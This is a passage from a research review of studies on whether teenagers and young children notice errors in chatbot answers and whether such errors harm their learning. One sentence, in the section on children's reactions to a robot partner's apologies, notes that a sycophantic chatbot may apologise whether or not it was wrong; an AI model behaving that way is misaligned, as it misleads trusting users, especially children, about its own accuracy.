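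The paper's title is more definite than the data allow. Based on the published averages and spreads, the text could plausibly have reduced over-reliance by as much as 27 percentage points or increased it by as much as 13. A 20-point reduction would matter a great deal in a school, and a study of this size could easily miss it. However, five of the six excluded students had read the longer text in under 30 seconds. Removing the most careless readers from only one group should have made the text look more effective than it was, so the weak result is a little more convincing.

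Puppart and Aru offer two explanations. The text may have taught the students little about ChatGPT's limits, perhaps because they already knew it makes mistakes. Students who read it said they had learned more than the others about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more about its limits and risks. Alternatively, knowing about AI may not change how people think when they have an answer in front of them. The students who read the longer text spent no more time deciding than the others.

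The second explanation seems more useful for teachers. A general warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes gives a student no way to find the mistake in the puzzle about the clocks. To do that, she has to work out what Tiit's clock shows if he believes that it is five minutes fast and that the time is 12:00. (It shows 12:05, while ChatGPT said 11:55.)

A rise in under-reliance also matters more when the chatbot is usually right. Suppose a student asks 200 questions a year, 2% of the answers are wrong, and she behaves like the Estonian students. Reading the text would lead her to accept one fewer wrong answer every three or four years, but to reject about 35 more right answers each year. Real students would probably reject fewer answers from a chatbot that was nearly always right, and rejecting an answer might only mean looking it up. Even so, a lesson that only makes students more suspicious could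 waste a lot of their time.

Other interventions have had better results. Puppart and Aru cite Morrill and Noetel (2023), who used a five-minute text to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance among university students. A French workshop described in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) improved how school students managed their use of an LLM in a science task.

### Science answers that fell short

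The French students had live conversations with an older version of ChatGPT. *The Illusion of Understanding*, the March 2026 revision of Abdelghani and colleagues' paper, lists the model as ChatGPT 3.5. The 63 students came from two public and two private schools in south-western France. Each worked on six science problems in one hour, on subjects such as the phases of the moon and why a pencil looks bent in a glass of water.

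After each answer from ChatGPT, students rated whether it had given them no useful information, general or incomplete information, or the information they needed. The researchers classed the same answers as good if they were clear and helped the student understand the mechanism, and as poor if they were vague, circular or an isolated fact. Because poor answers included insufficient ones as well as false ones, the study can't show what share of false statements the students missed.

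Students accepted 71.4% of the poor answers and 75.9% of the good ones. Their average d′, a measure of how well they distinguished good answers from poor ones, was 0.07, which is not significantly different from zero. Only 16 of the 63 students rated more than 70% of their answers correctly.

The 71% figure probably makes the students look more gullible than they were, because the researchers counted the middle rating, "general or incomplete", as acceptance. A student who gave that rating to a vague answer was describing it accurately, but was counted as having accepted a poor answer. But this doesn't explain why students gave the lowest rating to 24% of the good answers, almost as often as to the poor ones (29%). They seem to have had little idea which answers would help them.

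Even when students correctly rated a poor answer as unsatisfactory, they followed it up only 31.8% of the time. Fourteen students asked a total of 22 follow-up questions. Because students had spotted fewer than a third of the poor answers, about 9% of all poor answers led to a follow-up, close to the 8% in the first version of the paper.

The students behaved similarly with the questions they put to ChatGPT. For each problem, they could use the researchers' suggested question or write their own. The good suggestions produced a good answer 84% of the time, compared with 31% for the poor suggestions and 39% for the students' own questions. Students could barely tell the good suggestions from the poor ones, with an average d′ of 0.19. When they judged a suggestion to be poor, they still used it 76% of the time.

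Some of these students' difficulties had little to do with spotting faults. They had an hour to finish six problems and were copying the questions from paper into a laptop, and using a suggestion they thought was poor was quicker than writing a better one. Students doing homework can also be tempted to use a poor suggestion to save time.

On average, the students gave correct and complete explanations of their own for 51% of the problems, although ChatGPT could have helped them solve every problem if they had asked good questions.

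### Which students judged better

The Estonian students who took longer over ChatGPT's answers tended to reject more of them, whether the answers were right or wrong. Those who spent longer on the wrong answers accepted fewer of them (correlation −0.41), and Puppart and Aru take this as a sign that over-reliance comes partly from fast thinking. But students who spent longer on the right answers also rejected more of those (correlation 0.35).

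Thinking for longer may have made students more doubtful, or students who planned to solve the puzzle themselves may have started on it before answering the question about ChatGPT. Telling students to slow down might make them reject more answers, but these results give no reason to think they would get better at choosing which answers to reject.

Among the French students, those who thought they knew more about AI were worse at judging both the suggested questions and ChatGPT's answers. Abdelghani and colleagues measured this by asking how far students agreed with statements such as "I know ChatGPT's limitations" and "I know how to use ChatGPT for school tasks". Students who use chatbots often may learn how easy it is to get an answer but not how to tell whether it is good, especially if nobody tells them when they have accepted a bad one.

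Metacognition (monitoring and managing one's own thinking) had a more limited role than the researchers suggest. Students who said they set goals and checked their progress were better at judging the suggested questions, but the correlation was 0.3, which accounts for only about 9% of the differences in how well students judged them. The revised paper reports no similar link with judging ChatGPT's answers.

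Students were more likely to ask follow-up questions if they saw AI as less useful and less fair, and thought that using it for schoolwork took effort. They may find it more effort because asking follow-up questions is extra work.

Before each problem, the French students said how sure they were that they already knew something about it. Those who felt surer were worse at judging ChatGPT's answers. This seems to contradict common sense, since a student who knows that Jupiter has the shortest day of any planet should be quicker to object when a chatbot says Mercury.

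The most likely reason is that the researchers measured confidence rather than knowledge. A 14-year-old who has heard of fossils and rock layers may feel she knows the topic, and a fluent answer that uses the same words will sound right to her. Abdelghani and colleagues describe this as an illusion of understanding. They also cite research on illusory truth, in which adults come to believe false statements they have seen several times, even when they know the correct fact.

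Another possible reason would make the result less worrying. Many of the poor answers were incomplete rather than false, and a student who already understands the topic can fill in what is missing. She might call an incomplete answer useful because it was useful to her, and the researchers would have counted that as poor judgment.

The result could also be due to chance. It only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042), and the researchers looked at several possible predictors. Each student rated about six answers on average, so the individual d′ scores were very imprecise. A better test would quiz students on the topic first, then show them answers with specific false statements. Until someone does this with secondary students, the French study isn't a good reason to think that subject knowledge is useless for catching errors.

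A much larger study links reasoning ability to beliefs about AI, though not to catching errors. In *Almighty ChatGPT?*, Jaggy, Jansen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 870 gifted pupils in grades 6 to 8. In 2023, 20% thought generative AI was omniscient, and in 2024, 16% did. More intelligent pupils were less likely to think so. Among the 512 pupils followed over the year, views did not change overall, but those who scored higher on intelligence and enjoyed effortful thinking were more likely to revise theirs.

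These pupils had all been identified as gifted, so the belief that ChatGPT knows everything may be more common in ordinary classes. Jaggy and colleagues worry that AI could widen educational inequality, because the pupils who most need to question it are the least likely to do so. That is plausible, but a pupil who realises that ChatGPT doesn't know everything can still accept a wrong answer, as most of the Estonian students probably did.

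Older teenagers may also have a better idea of what makes a chatbot trustworthy. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), students in workshops built their own chatbots and chose how the chatbots should talk. On a scale from 1 to 3, students aged 10 to 13 set their chatbots' confidence at 2.6 on average, while those aged 14 to 18 set it at 2.3. The older group also chose more transparency, meaning the chatbot would explain its limits and sources.

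Age may not explain the difference, because only 24 younger students and 15 older ones took part, and the younger group went to a two-day camp while the older group met online over six weeks. One of the younger students also understood very well that confidence and accuracy are different. This student built a chatbot to give wrong answers and turned its confidence up so that it would sound sure of them.

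### What teenagers say about their own judgement

Teenagers are divided on whether they can judge information from AI. In *Teaching the AI-native generation*, Tomescu (2025), who works on AI products at Oxford University Press, describes the publisher's survey of 2,000 UK students aged 13 to 18. In the survey, 47% felt confident that they could identify accurate information from AI, 32% said they couldn't tell whether it was true, and 21% were unsure. 48% wanted teachers to explain how to judge such information.

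News coverage sometimes confused this skill with telling whether a person or a machine made something. The 32% were talking about whether AI content is true, but the headline of Maskery (2025) was *One in three secondary pupils say they struggle to spot AI content*. The pupils' answers may also reflect doubts about AI-made pictures and videos, so the survey is only a rough guide to how they see a chatbot's homework help.

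Of these teenagers, 47% said they could judge AI's accuracy, but they aren't necessarily the ones who can. In France, the students who thought they knew most about ChatGPT were worse at judging its answers. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 153 Chinese middle school students for *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, and their interviews suggested that students generally trusted AI and overestimated how well they understood it.

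Saying that you can't always tell when a chatbot is wrong is also different from doubting a particular answer. A student may agree in a survey that AI makes mistakes and still copy its solution to question 4 because that solution looks fine. Some pupils don't even have the general doubt. In the classroom study *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler, 2026), 39% of 23 German pupils aged 9 to 13 thought that an AI tutor's answers were always correct, although they had just been told otherwise in a video.

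Older students can describe sensible ways of checking a chatbot's answers. *From initial trust to critical reconstruction* (Zhou, 2026) reports interviews with 21 students aged 15 to 18 at two schools in south-western China, held between April and June 2025. All had used generative AI for science for at least three months. They often started by trusting a fluent answer, then looked for contradictions in it or compared it with other sources. If it seemed unreliable, they changed the prompt, kept only the parts they trusted or stopped using AI for that task. How much they checked depended partly on how much time they had and what their teachers expected.

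Zhou asked students about specific recent pieces of work, which should give more accurate accounts than asking whether they usually check. But students can't report errors they never noticed, and those are the errors that matter most here. Interviews and surveys therefore can't replace a test in which the researcher knows which answers are wrong.

The newest UK survey is more about habits. Oxford University Press' *New research shows teenagers are divided over AI use for schoolwork* (June 2026) reported on almost 4,000 students aged 13 to 18. Only 15% said they had been given enough guidance on AI. In a short writing exercise, 72% of the students who were allowed to use AI chose not to. Some students may avoid a chatbot's errors by not using it, at least when the task is easy enough to do alone.

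### Would students do better with today's chatbots?

No large study seems to have measured yet how many errors secondary students catch in a 2026 model's answers. We can't assume that the results from Estonia and France still apply, because chatbots have changed in ways that could make errors easier or harder to detect.

Current models make far fewer mistakes on school maths than GPT-4o did, and a leading model would probably not say that an object weighs minus 200 grams. If today's errors are mostly subtle, students may catch an even smaller share than the Estonians did. Students might also check less because they see fewer errors. The Estonian students saw four wrong answers in about twenty minutes, while a student with a good chatbot might see four in a year.

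Better models should help more with insufficient answers. The French students had to describe each problem's picture in words, but students can now photograph the whole page, although models still sometimes misread it. When the chatbot gets more of the question, it should give fewer vague answers, so fewer students should need to spot them.

People may also learn when to trust a chatbot if they find out quickly whether it was right. In the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants saw the correct answer after each question. Within a few rounds, they adjusted how much they relied on an LLM's advice according to how accurate it had been. The participants weren't school students. The researchers also point out that such feedback is probably rare outside the laboratory, because people mostly ask LLMs about things they don't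 know.

Neither the Estonian nor the French students got this kind of feedback as they worked, and homework usually doesn't provide it either. A student who copies a wrong method may get the marked work back a week later, and by then she may not remember which answers came from the chatbot.

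## Can younger children tell when a chatbot is wrong?

Young children can often spot a mistake about something they already know, and from about the age of four they become wary of whoever made it. But children often ask chatbots about things they don't know. No published study seems to have measured how many factual errors primary school pupils catch in a chatbot's answers. The closest evidence comes from experiments with robots, voice assistants and puzzles, and from early results of a University of Michigan project.

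### How young children choose whom to believe

Selective trust is a child's tendency to learn from sources that have been accurate before and to discount those that haven't. In the standard experiment, a child watches two people name familiar objects. One calls a ball a ball, and the other calls it a shoe. Each then gives an unfamiliar object a different made-up name, and the child chooses which name to believe.

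Four-year-olds tend to believe the person who named familiar objects correctly, as Orticio, Meyer and Kidd (2024) explain in *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*. Children this age also respond to how often someone is right, rather than just sorting people into reliable and unreliable.

Children treat machines similarly. Li and Yow (2023) tested 3- to 5-year-olds in Singapore, in an experiment their university described in *Robots vs. humans*. Each child heard either a woman or a small humanoid robot name objects, such as a ball or a book, correctly or incorrectly. Children accepted new names from an accurate human or robot. Those older than about four and a half tended to reject new names from an inaccurate human or robot. The younger ones were more willing to believe an inaccurate human than an inaccurate robot.

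### A partner that starts getting things wrong

A chatbot usually gives a child many correct answers before a wrong one. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) tested a similar sequence with 168 US children aged 4 to 7 and 168 adults. Each played an online game with a pre-recorded partner, either a woman or a robot. In each of eight rounds, the player saw an unfamiliar object and three possible names, heard the partner's choice and then picked a name. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four.

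The table shows how many players picked the partner's name. The ranges cover six groups of 28 players, which differed in who the partner was and how the partner reacted to mistakes.

| Round | Partner's record so far | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 61% | 81% |
| 6 | Four right, one wrong | 57–68% | 75–96% |
| 7 | Four right, two wrong | 7–43% | 39–64% |
| 8 | Four right, three wrong | 11–25% | 32–46% |

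Most children forgave one mistake but not two. Once the partner had made a mistake, the share of its answers that 6- and 7-year-olds accepted fell by 45 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for adults. The drop for 4- and 5-year-olds wasn't clearly different from either group's. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that children who have started school take a word game more seriously as learning, while adults have more experience with sources that are only sometimes right.

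The comparison with adults isn't quite fair, because an experimenter guided the children over Zoom while the adults played alone. Nearly all the children also had a parent with a degree.

The partner's reaction to its mistakes also affected children's trust. When the partner apologised, the 6- and 7-year-olds trusted the robot more than the human. Flanagan and colleagues think these children may have found a robot's apology more sincere because they didn't expect one. This trust could mislead a child using a sycophantic chatbot, which may apologise whether or not it was wrong.

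The game differed from a real chatbot mainly in telling players after every round whether the partner had been right. Without that feedback, a child couldn't know that the strange object isn't a "lorp". The experiment shows that children respond quickly to errors they know about, but it didn't test whether they could find errors themselves.

### What children do after a run of true statements

Orticio and colleagues measured how much children check a claim before accepting it. In their first experiment, 60 children aged 4 to 6 judged ten statements about animals. Half the children got only true statements, and the other half got some false ones. The first group judged an average of 9.4 out of 10 correctly, and the second group averaged 8.4.

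The children then heard a claim they couldn't judge from memory, that all "zorpies", a kind of cartoon alien, have exactly three eyes under their glasses. They could look under the glasses of up to 20 zorpies before deciding. Children who had heard only true statements checked 2.2 zorpies on average, while those who had heard some false ones checked 6.6. A few children who checked all or nearly all the zorpies raised the second average, and the typical difference was only one or two zorpies.

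A few extra checks can make a child much more likely to find an error. If two of the 20 zorpies had the wrong number of eyes, a child who checked two zorpies would find at least one error 19% of the time, compared with 59% for a child who checked seven.

In a second experiment, 62 children heard the animal statements as separate search results in different voices. The more false statements the children had heard, the more zorpies they checked, and this effect was stronger in older children.

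The children who had heard only true statements checked least, which supports the idea that students may check less as chatbots improve. But checking a zorpie took one click and gave a clear answer, while checking a chatbot's account of the Vikings means finding a book or asking an adult. The false animal statements were also easy to recognise, so they could alert children to the need to check, but a child who doesn't notice a chatbot's errors gets no such warning.

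### Errors about unfamiliar things

Some children test a chatbot on what they already know. In *Ask Me Anything*, Vahedian Movahed and Martin (2025) describe a spring 2023 trial with 63 pupils in the first, sixth, seventh and eighth grades at a US public school. The pupils spent three to ten minutes with a chatbot that answered questions about dinosaurs, astronomy or shoes. It used an OpenAI model that is now long out of date. One seventh-grader asked it how big a T. rex is and which dinosaur can fly, questions she thought she could answer herself. When its answers matched hers, she decided she could rely on it.

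One of her questions was harder than it looks, because pterodactyls could fly but weren't dinosaurs. A child who thinks they were dinosaurs would accept an answer that repeated that mistake.

Her method is selective trust applied to a chatbot. It works fairly well with people, because someone who keeps misnaming everyday objects is probably a bad guide to unusual ones. It works less well with an LLM, which is most reliable on facts that appear often in its training text. Most of a child's general knowledge is made up of such facts, so a chatbot can answer all her test questions correctly and still be wrong about something obscure. This is an inference from how LLMs work, and Vahedian Movahed and Martin didn't test it.

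Children catch chatbot errors on subjects they know unusually well. Dangol, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AI just keeps guessing*, cite earlier research in which children expert in Pokémon or Star Wars readily noticed ChatGPT's mistakes on those subjects. On unfamiliar topics, children were more likely to trust ChatGPT too much. In one workshop, middle-school pupils found a wrong answer convincing partly because it was neatly organised.

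Students can miss even an absurd error. Dangol and colleagues recount a *New York Times* report about US eighth-graders (usually aged 13 or 14) who were researching prophets for a lesson on the graphic novel *Persepolis*. An AI-assisted search told them that Moses, whom it called a Christian prophet, got chocolate stains out of T-shirts, and they wrote it down. They may not have known enough about Moses to see that the answer was wrong.

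### Puzzles children could solve and GPT-4o couldn't

Dangol and colleagues avoided the problem of unfamiliar topics by making sure the children could work out the right answer. They used visual puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test for AI systems. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, one "before" and one "after". The player works out the rule that turns the first into the second, then applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the tallest bar has to become blue and the shortest red.

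The participants were 21 children aged 6 to 11 at a summer camp at the University of Washington. They worked in small groups with adult researchers in two 90-minute sessions. In the first, they solved a puzzle themselves, asked GPT-4o to solve it and then asked for an explanation. In the second, they typed hints to help GPT-4o and watched how its answer changed.

The children expected a lot of AI at first, and one 6-year-old said that it "kind of knows everything", but they soon changed their minds. GPT-4o got many of the puzzles wrong, and its coloured grids were so unlike the right answers that even children who weren't yet fluent readers noticed at once. The children also saw that it gave a different answer each time they asked, which led an 8-year-old to conclude that it "just keeps guessing".

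Errors in the written explanations were harder to catch. GPT-4o once wrote that it had kept the corners of a grid white, then that it had made a teal frame around a white centre. A 10-year-old thought the explanation was right but that GPT-4o had carried it out badly. An 11-year-old in the same group saw that a teal frame can't have white corners. Another explanation mentioned a pattern without describing it, and a 10-year-old said he didn't understand it.

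These examples suggest that children find it easier to compare two pictures than to find a contradiction in a paragraph. But the researchers didn't count how many errors of each kind the children caught or missed, so the study gives no detection rate. The children had also usually solved the puzzle before they saw GPT-4o's attempt. A child doing homework has less reason to ask a chatbot if she already has the right answer.

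The activity may still be a good way to show young children that AI can fail at something they find easy, but Dangol and colleagues didn't test whether the children became more careful with other AI answers afterwards. A teacher repeating the activity would also have to choose the model and puzzles carefully, because newer models solve many more ARC puzzles than GPT-4o did.

### Explanations that go round in circles

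A child who doesn't know the answer to a question may still notice when an explanation is circular, meaning that it only repeats the question. Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, tested this with 310 US children aged 4 to 6. For each of five science questions, an experimenter read out two explanations, one from a voice assistant such as Alexa and one from a person. One source always gave a proper explanation, and the other always gave a circular one.

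One question was how fish breathe underwater. The proper explanation was that they take in water through their gills and oxygen from it enters their blood. The circular one was that fish breathe under the water and don't live on land. This is true but doesn't explain how they breathe, so it is an insufficient answer rather than a hallucination.

The person was another child in the first experiment and a teacher in the second. Most children preferred the voice assistant in both. Children were about as likely to call a teacher's circular explanations "not very good" as "very good", but most called the voice assistant's "very good".

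Children seem to have taken the quality of explanations into account, though less for a voice assistant than for a teacher. Haber and colleagues' conclusion that children seem to ignore the quality of the assistant's explanations is therefore a little too strong. In the experiment with the teacher, more children sided with the assistant when its explanations were proper than when they were circular. When the teacher gave the proper explanations, children were evenly split on which source was better at answering science questions.

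The comparison also favoured the assistant, because each child chose the voice assistant she knew most about, while the teacher was only a picture of someone who supposedly worked at her school. Familiarity might explain some of the preference. Six-year-olds leaned towards the teacher more than four-year-olds did, perhaps because they had spent more time with teachers.

### What children think makes a chatbot trustworthy

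A minority of young children think that AI is never wrong. In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026) asked 37 US children aged 6 to 10 about a "SmartBot" that could write and make pictures. Eight of them (22%) said it always gives correct information. Because the sample was so small, the true figure among similar children could plausibly be from 11% to 37%.

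The children looked at short texts and pictures and decided whether each came from the SmartBot or from a human teacher. They were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing, while adults were right 59% of the time. This main result measures whether they could tell who had made something, not whether they could spot errors in it. A child could think that a person wrote a chatbot's paragraph about the moon and still notice a false statement in it.

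Children also don't always choose the source they trust most. Goldstein, Gattei and Calero (2026), in *Children's learning preferences for platforms and human informants*, asked 123 Argentine fourth- and fifth-graders how they would learn about earthquakes and about "blickets", a made-up word. The children chose a book or a digital source such as Google over a person in 74% of cases, although they rated people as more trustworthy. They chose people more often for blickets, about which they knew nothing, than for earthquakes. The study used hypothetical choices and grouped books with websites, so it provides little evidence about chatbots in particular.

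Children may also mean something other than accuracy when they call a chatbot trustworthy. Ozturk and colleagues studied workshops that included 76 second- and third-graders, who built talking AI versions of toys. None of these children's chatbots had the lowest confidence setting. Some of the children judged trustworthiness by behaviour, and their teacher said one class wouldn't trust a character because it had eaten a whole picnic.

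Students aged 10 to 13 made 34 chatbots for hobbies and fun, ten of which were meant to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One student called two chatbots trustworthy because both did what they were meant to do, even though one was supposed to be wrong. A child who tells a researcher that she trusts a chatbot may therefore mean that it is kind or does its job.

Ozturk and colleagues also planted false answers in the chatbots, but didn't report how often students noticed them. Their software did this only when a student's instructions to the chatbot were vague or inconsistent, and stopped once the instructions improved. One student noticed many hallucinations, added a rule telling the chatbot to double-check its information, and said this helped a lot. The rule may have helped partly because it switched off the planted errors, but clear instructions to an ordinary chatbot don't guarantee true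 answers.

### The University of Michigan study

Bakhtiari and Girouard's *Age Related Differences in Children's Recognition of Errors made by AI Chatbots* is the most direct test of whether children notice chatbot errors. Children aged 7 to 14 see statements from two adults, two doctors or two chatbots, and say which of the two made an error. After 149 of the planned 288 responses, younger children had identified the error less often than older ones.

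Bakhtiari and Girouard give no detection rates for this interim result. They describe the errors as grammatical, so older children may do better simply because they read better. The task is also easier than spotting errors during homework, because the children know that one of the two statements contains an error, and guessing will be right half the time.

An earlier plan for the project, *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025), included fabricated answers and logical errors as well as typos. Separate results for each type of error would be much more useful, because a child can spot a missing letter in a sentence about vaccines without knowing whether the sentence is true.

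The same project suggests that many children already prefer to ask people about some subjects. In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, Murugavel and Girouard asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 whom they would ask about their own health. The children chose a doctor over a chatbot 98% of the time, but a grown-up who wasn't a doctor only 60% of the time. They preferred the chatbot to the grown-up the other 40% of the time, and might have to spot its mistakes on their own.

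## Do a chatbot's errors harm learning?

Errors that students don't notice can sharply lower their marks on the affected problems, but it is much less certain that the students will know less a week later. Two experiments with planted errors seem to conflict. In one, adults got roughly half as many practice problems right when a chatbot misled them. In the other, learners improved at maths even though every piece of feedback contained an error.

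In the best-known trial with school students, held in Turkey, a chatbot that was often wrong lowered test scores. But most of the students who used it simply asked for the answer, and copying even correct answers can harm learning.

### Wrong answers in a statistics lesson

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for people learning introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the material. The 177 participants, who were college students and other adults, worked through practice problems. They could ask the chatbot for help whenever they liked, and could also use an online textbook and search engines. The researchers asked them to report any problem by pressing a button under the chatbot's answer, and offered a small bonus for doing so.

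Even so, participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a release from Li's university. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right on average, compared with 60% to 66% for those who encountered none.

Participants did these problems with the chatbot open, so the scores don't show what they could do alone afterwards. Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that undetected errors harmed learning outcomes and self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can succeed at a task. They describe the setting as quasi-experimental, meaning that chance alone didn't decide who met an error. People who ask a chatbot more questions may differ from those who ask fewer, and the researchers used statistical methods to allow for such differences. A gap of about 35 percentage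 points is too large to dismiss, but its exact size is less certain than it would be in a fully randomised experiment.

Some participants missed errors because they checked an answer only if it conflicted with something they already knew. This works for an expert, but someone who has never learned what a standard deviation is knows nothing that would conflict with a wrong definition. Others assumed the chatbot was more likely to be right than they were because it sounded confident. Participants who trusted it less correctly reported errors more often. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, have since studied chatbot designs that might counter this overtrust.

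The errors lowered practice scores more for women and for participants with less prior knowledge. Participants who had used chatbots less and those who weren't native English speakers were less likely to report errors. The score drops don't measure how many errors people noticed, so women may have noticed as many as men but relied more on the wrong answers they missed. The study can't show whether the same groups of school students would be worst affected, but a pupil starting a new topic almost always has little prior knowledge of it.

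Li therefore suggests keeping chatbots away from students who are new to a concept and allowing chatbots once students know the basics and are revising. That seems a sensible way to guard against undetected errors, though it wouldn't stop students from copying.

The harm from these errors depends on how often a student meets one and how many problems each one affects. In the earlier example, a student gets four wrong answers a year from a chatbot with a 2% error rate. If each wrong answer affects one practice problem, a 35-point drop would mean one or two fewer correct solutions all year. But if the chatbot gives her a wrong definition at the start of a topic and she uses it in 30 problems, that one mistake could mean about ten fewer correct solutions.

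### Maths feedback that was always wrong

In *When LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues planted errors in an intelligent tutoring system, software that sets problems and gives feedback on a student's work. Such systems traditionally follow fixed rules, but an LLM had written the feedback in this one. The researchers randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups of about 63. Everyone worked on twelve maths problems covering three learning objectives.

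One group got only accurate feedback. In the second group, half of the feedback contained errors, and in the third, all of it did. The fourth group got no feedback. The researchers measured learning gains with two questions that learners answered before and after each lesson.

| Feedback | Significant gain from first test to second | Gain compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All accurate | Yes | Significantly higher |
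| Half with errors | None reported | No significant difference reported |
| All with errors | Yes | Significantly higher |

Learners whose feedback was always wrong were also more confused than those with no feedback, and they spent longer on the task. Groups that received more errors thought the feedback was less accurate. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that noticing the errors led these learners to spend more time on the feedback and think harder about the maths.

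The extra time could be a simpler explanation for the gain. Someone who spends longer on twelve maths problems gets more practice, even if the feedback is useless. The group without feedback may have moved on quickly because they had nothing to read. To find out whether the errors themselves helped, researchers would need a group that spent the same time on the problems without seeing the errors.

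Feedback that is wrong half the time could plausibly teach people less than feedback that is always wrong, because a learner can discover that feedback is always wrong and ignore it. When only half is wrong, she has to decide each time whether to trust it. A student like Dev, who rejected nearly everything in the earlier example, would cope well with feedback that is always wrong, even though his d′ is zero. With half-wrong feedback, he would also reject nearly all of the correct half.

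But the half-wrong group's result could just as easily be chance. When one group's gain is statistically significant and another's isn't, the difference between them may still be small. With about 63 people in each group and only two questions per test, a few lucky answers could determine whether a group's gain was significant. The experiment gives some reason to think that people can learn despite a chatbot's errors, but not that a chatbot should make more of them.

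Prior knowledge affected only how accurate learners thought the feedback was. Those who knew more maths were better at recognising wrong feedback as inaccurate, which fits the idea that subject knowledge helps people catch errors. Steinbach and colleagues examined this idea better than the French study did because they measured knowledge directly, though with a very short test. The French study measured only how confident students felt about a topic.

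The published summary is inconsistent about whether learners found wrong feedback useful. In one sentence, the group with errors in all its feedback rated it more useful than the other two feedback groups rated theirs. In another, perceived usefulness fell as errors increased, which is given as a reason for researchers to measure learning instead of relying on people's impressions. That reasoning makes sense only if perceived usefulness fell, so "more useful" in the first sentence is probably a mistake for "less useful".

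An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024), shows how much good feedback can help. They tested 274 people on four areas of maths. Those who got help from ChatGPT gained 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got none. Human-written help produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

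The participants were adults recruited online, and the researchers had first removed ChatGPT's wrong answers, as the US broadcaster KQED reported. They did much of this by asking ChatGPT the same question repeatedly and keeping the most common answer, which cut its error rate from 47% to 2% in intermediate algebra but only from 29% to 13% in statistics. The 17% gain therefore measures what mostly correct help can do. Steinbach and colleagues' result is surprising because feedback that was always wrong also beat no feedback.

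Both experiments involved short lessons, and the later one used the same two test questions before and after the lesson. A learner could improve on those questions without being able to solve a different problem on the same topic. The summary describes the participants only as learners, so the result may not apply to schoolchildren.

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the teams' different comparisons. Li and colleagues asked whether people do worse with a chatbot that makes errors than with one that doesn't. Steinbach and colleagues found that people did better with wrong feedback than with no feedback. Wrong help could easily be worse than correct help and still better than no help.

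In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had participants practise high school maths problems and then take a test on similar problems without help. During practice, some saw only the correct answers, some also saw a correct explanation from an LLM, and some saw an incorrect one. The incorrect explanations contained arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People who saw them gained less than those who saw correct explanations, but more than those who saw only the answers.

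This result comes from a later test without the chatbot, so it is better evidence about learning than the practice scores in Li and colleagues' study. But it covers a fairly harmless kind of error, since a solution with an arithmetic slip can still teach the right method. Kumar and colleagues found in their first experiment, with 1,200 participants, that people improved because they adopted the strategies in the explanations. Someone who reads an explanation with a wrong strategy might therefore adopt that strategy instead.

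One problem from the Turkish trial shows the difference. Students had to find the line that passes through (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The correct answer is 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. Suppose a chatbot uses the right method but adds 4 and 9 to get 11, so it answers 2x − 3y + 11 = 0. A student who puts the point into this equation gets −2 instead of 0 and knows that something is wrong. Even if she doesn't check, she has seen that parallel lines have the same slope.

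Now suppose the chatbot takes the slope of the original line to be 2 instead of 2/3, a mistake the teachers expected from students. It would give y = 2x + 7. This line passes through (−2, 3), so the student's check succeeds, but the line isn't parallel to the original. She could end up with a wrong answer and a wrong way of reading slopes, which would affect every later problem of this type.

How easy the errors are to notice probably matters as much as what kind they are. Steinbach and colleagues' learners rated feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors, whereas most errors in the statistics lesson went unreported. Jake Hofman, one of Kumar's co-authors, described a separate study in which people used an LLM search tool based on GPT-3.5 to choose between cars. When the tool gave a wrong figure, they mostly didn't notice and often chose the wrong car. A wrong figure looks just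 like a right one, and a misleading definition of an ordinal variable, the kind of error that most worried Herklotz and colleagues in Munich, looks just like a correct definition.

Frequent errors are also easier to notice. Someone who gets twelve wrong pieces of feedback in a row has many chances to become suspicious, but a student with a good chatbot may go months without seeing an error. The always-wrong condition is therefore a poor guide to homework with a current model, where errors are rare and a student who ignored the chatbot would be rejecting mostly correct answers.

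A learner who suspects an error still has to find the right answer. Tutoring systems usually mark each attempt, so a learner who follows a bad hint finds out that her answer is wrong. If Steinbach and colleagues' system did this, the marking could have limited the damage from its feedback. In Kumar and colleagues' first experiment, people saw the correct answer along with the LLM's explanation. If the researchers also showed the correct answer when they introduced errors, participants could see that the explanation reached a wrong answer.

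The adults learning statistics had a textbook and the internet, so they could also have found the right answers. But they had no reason to look unless they suspected an error. With most homework, too, the right method is in the student's exercise book, but she won't open it to check an answer that seems fine.

### When mistakes help people learn

Teachers have long used deliberate mistakes to help students learn. In an erroneous worked example, students have to find or explain the mistake in a solution. A teacher might show a class the claim that 0.25 is bigger than 0.7 because 25 is bigger than 7, and ask what went wrong. A pupil who can explain that the 7 stands for seven tenths has dealt with a misconception she may have had herself. Nagashima (2026) cites research in which correcting wrong solutions gave people a deeper understanding than studying correct ones alone.

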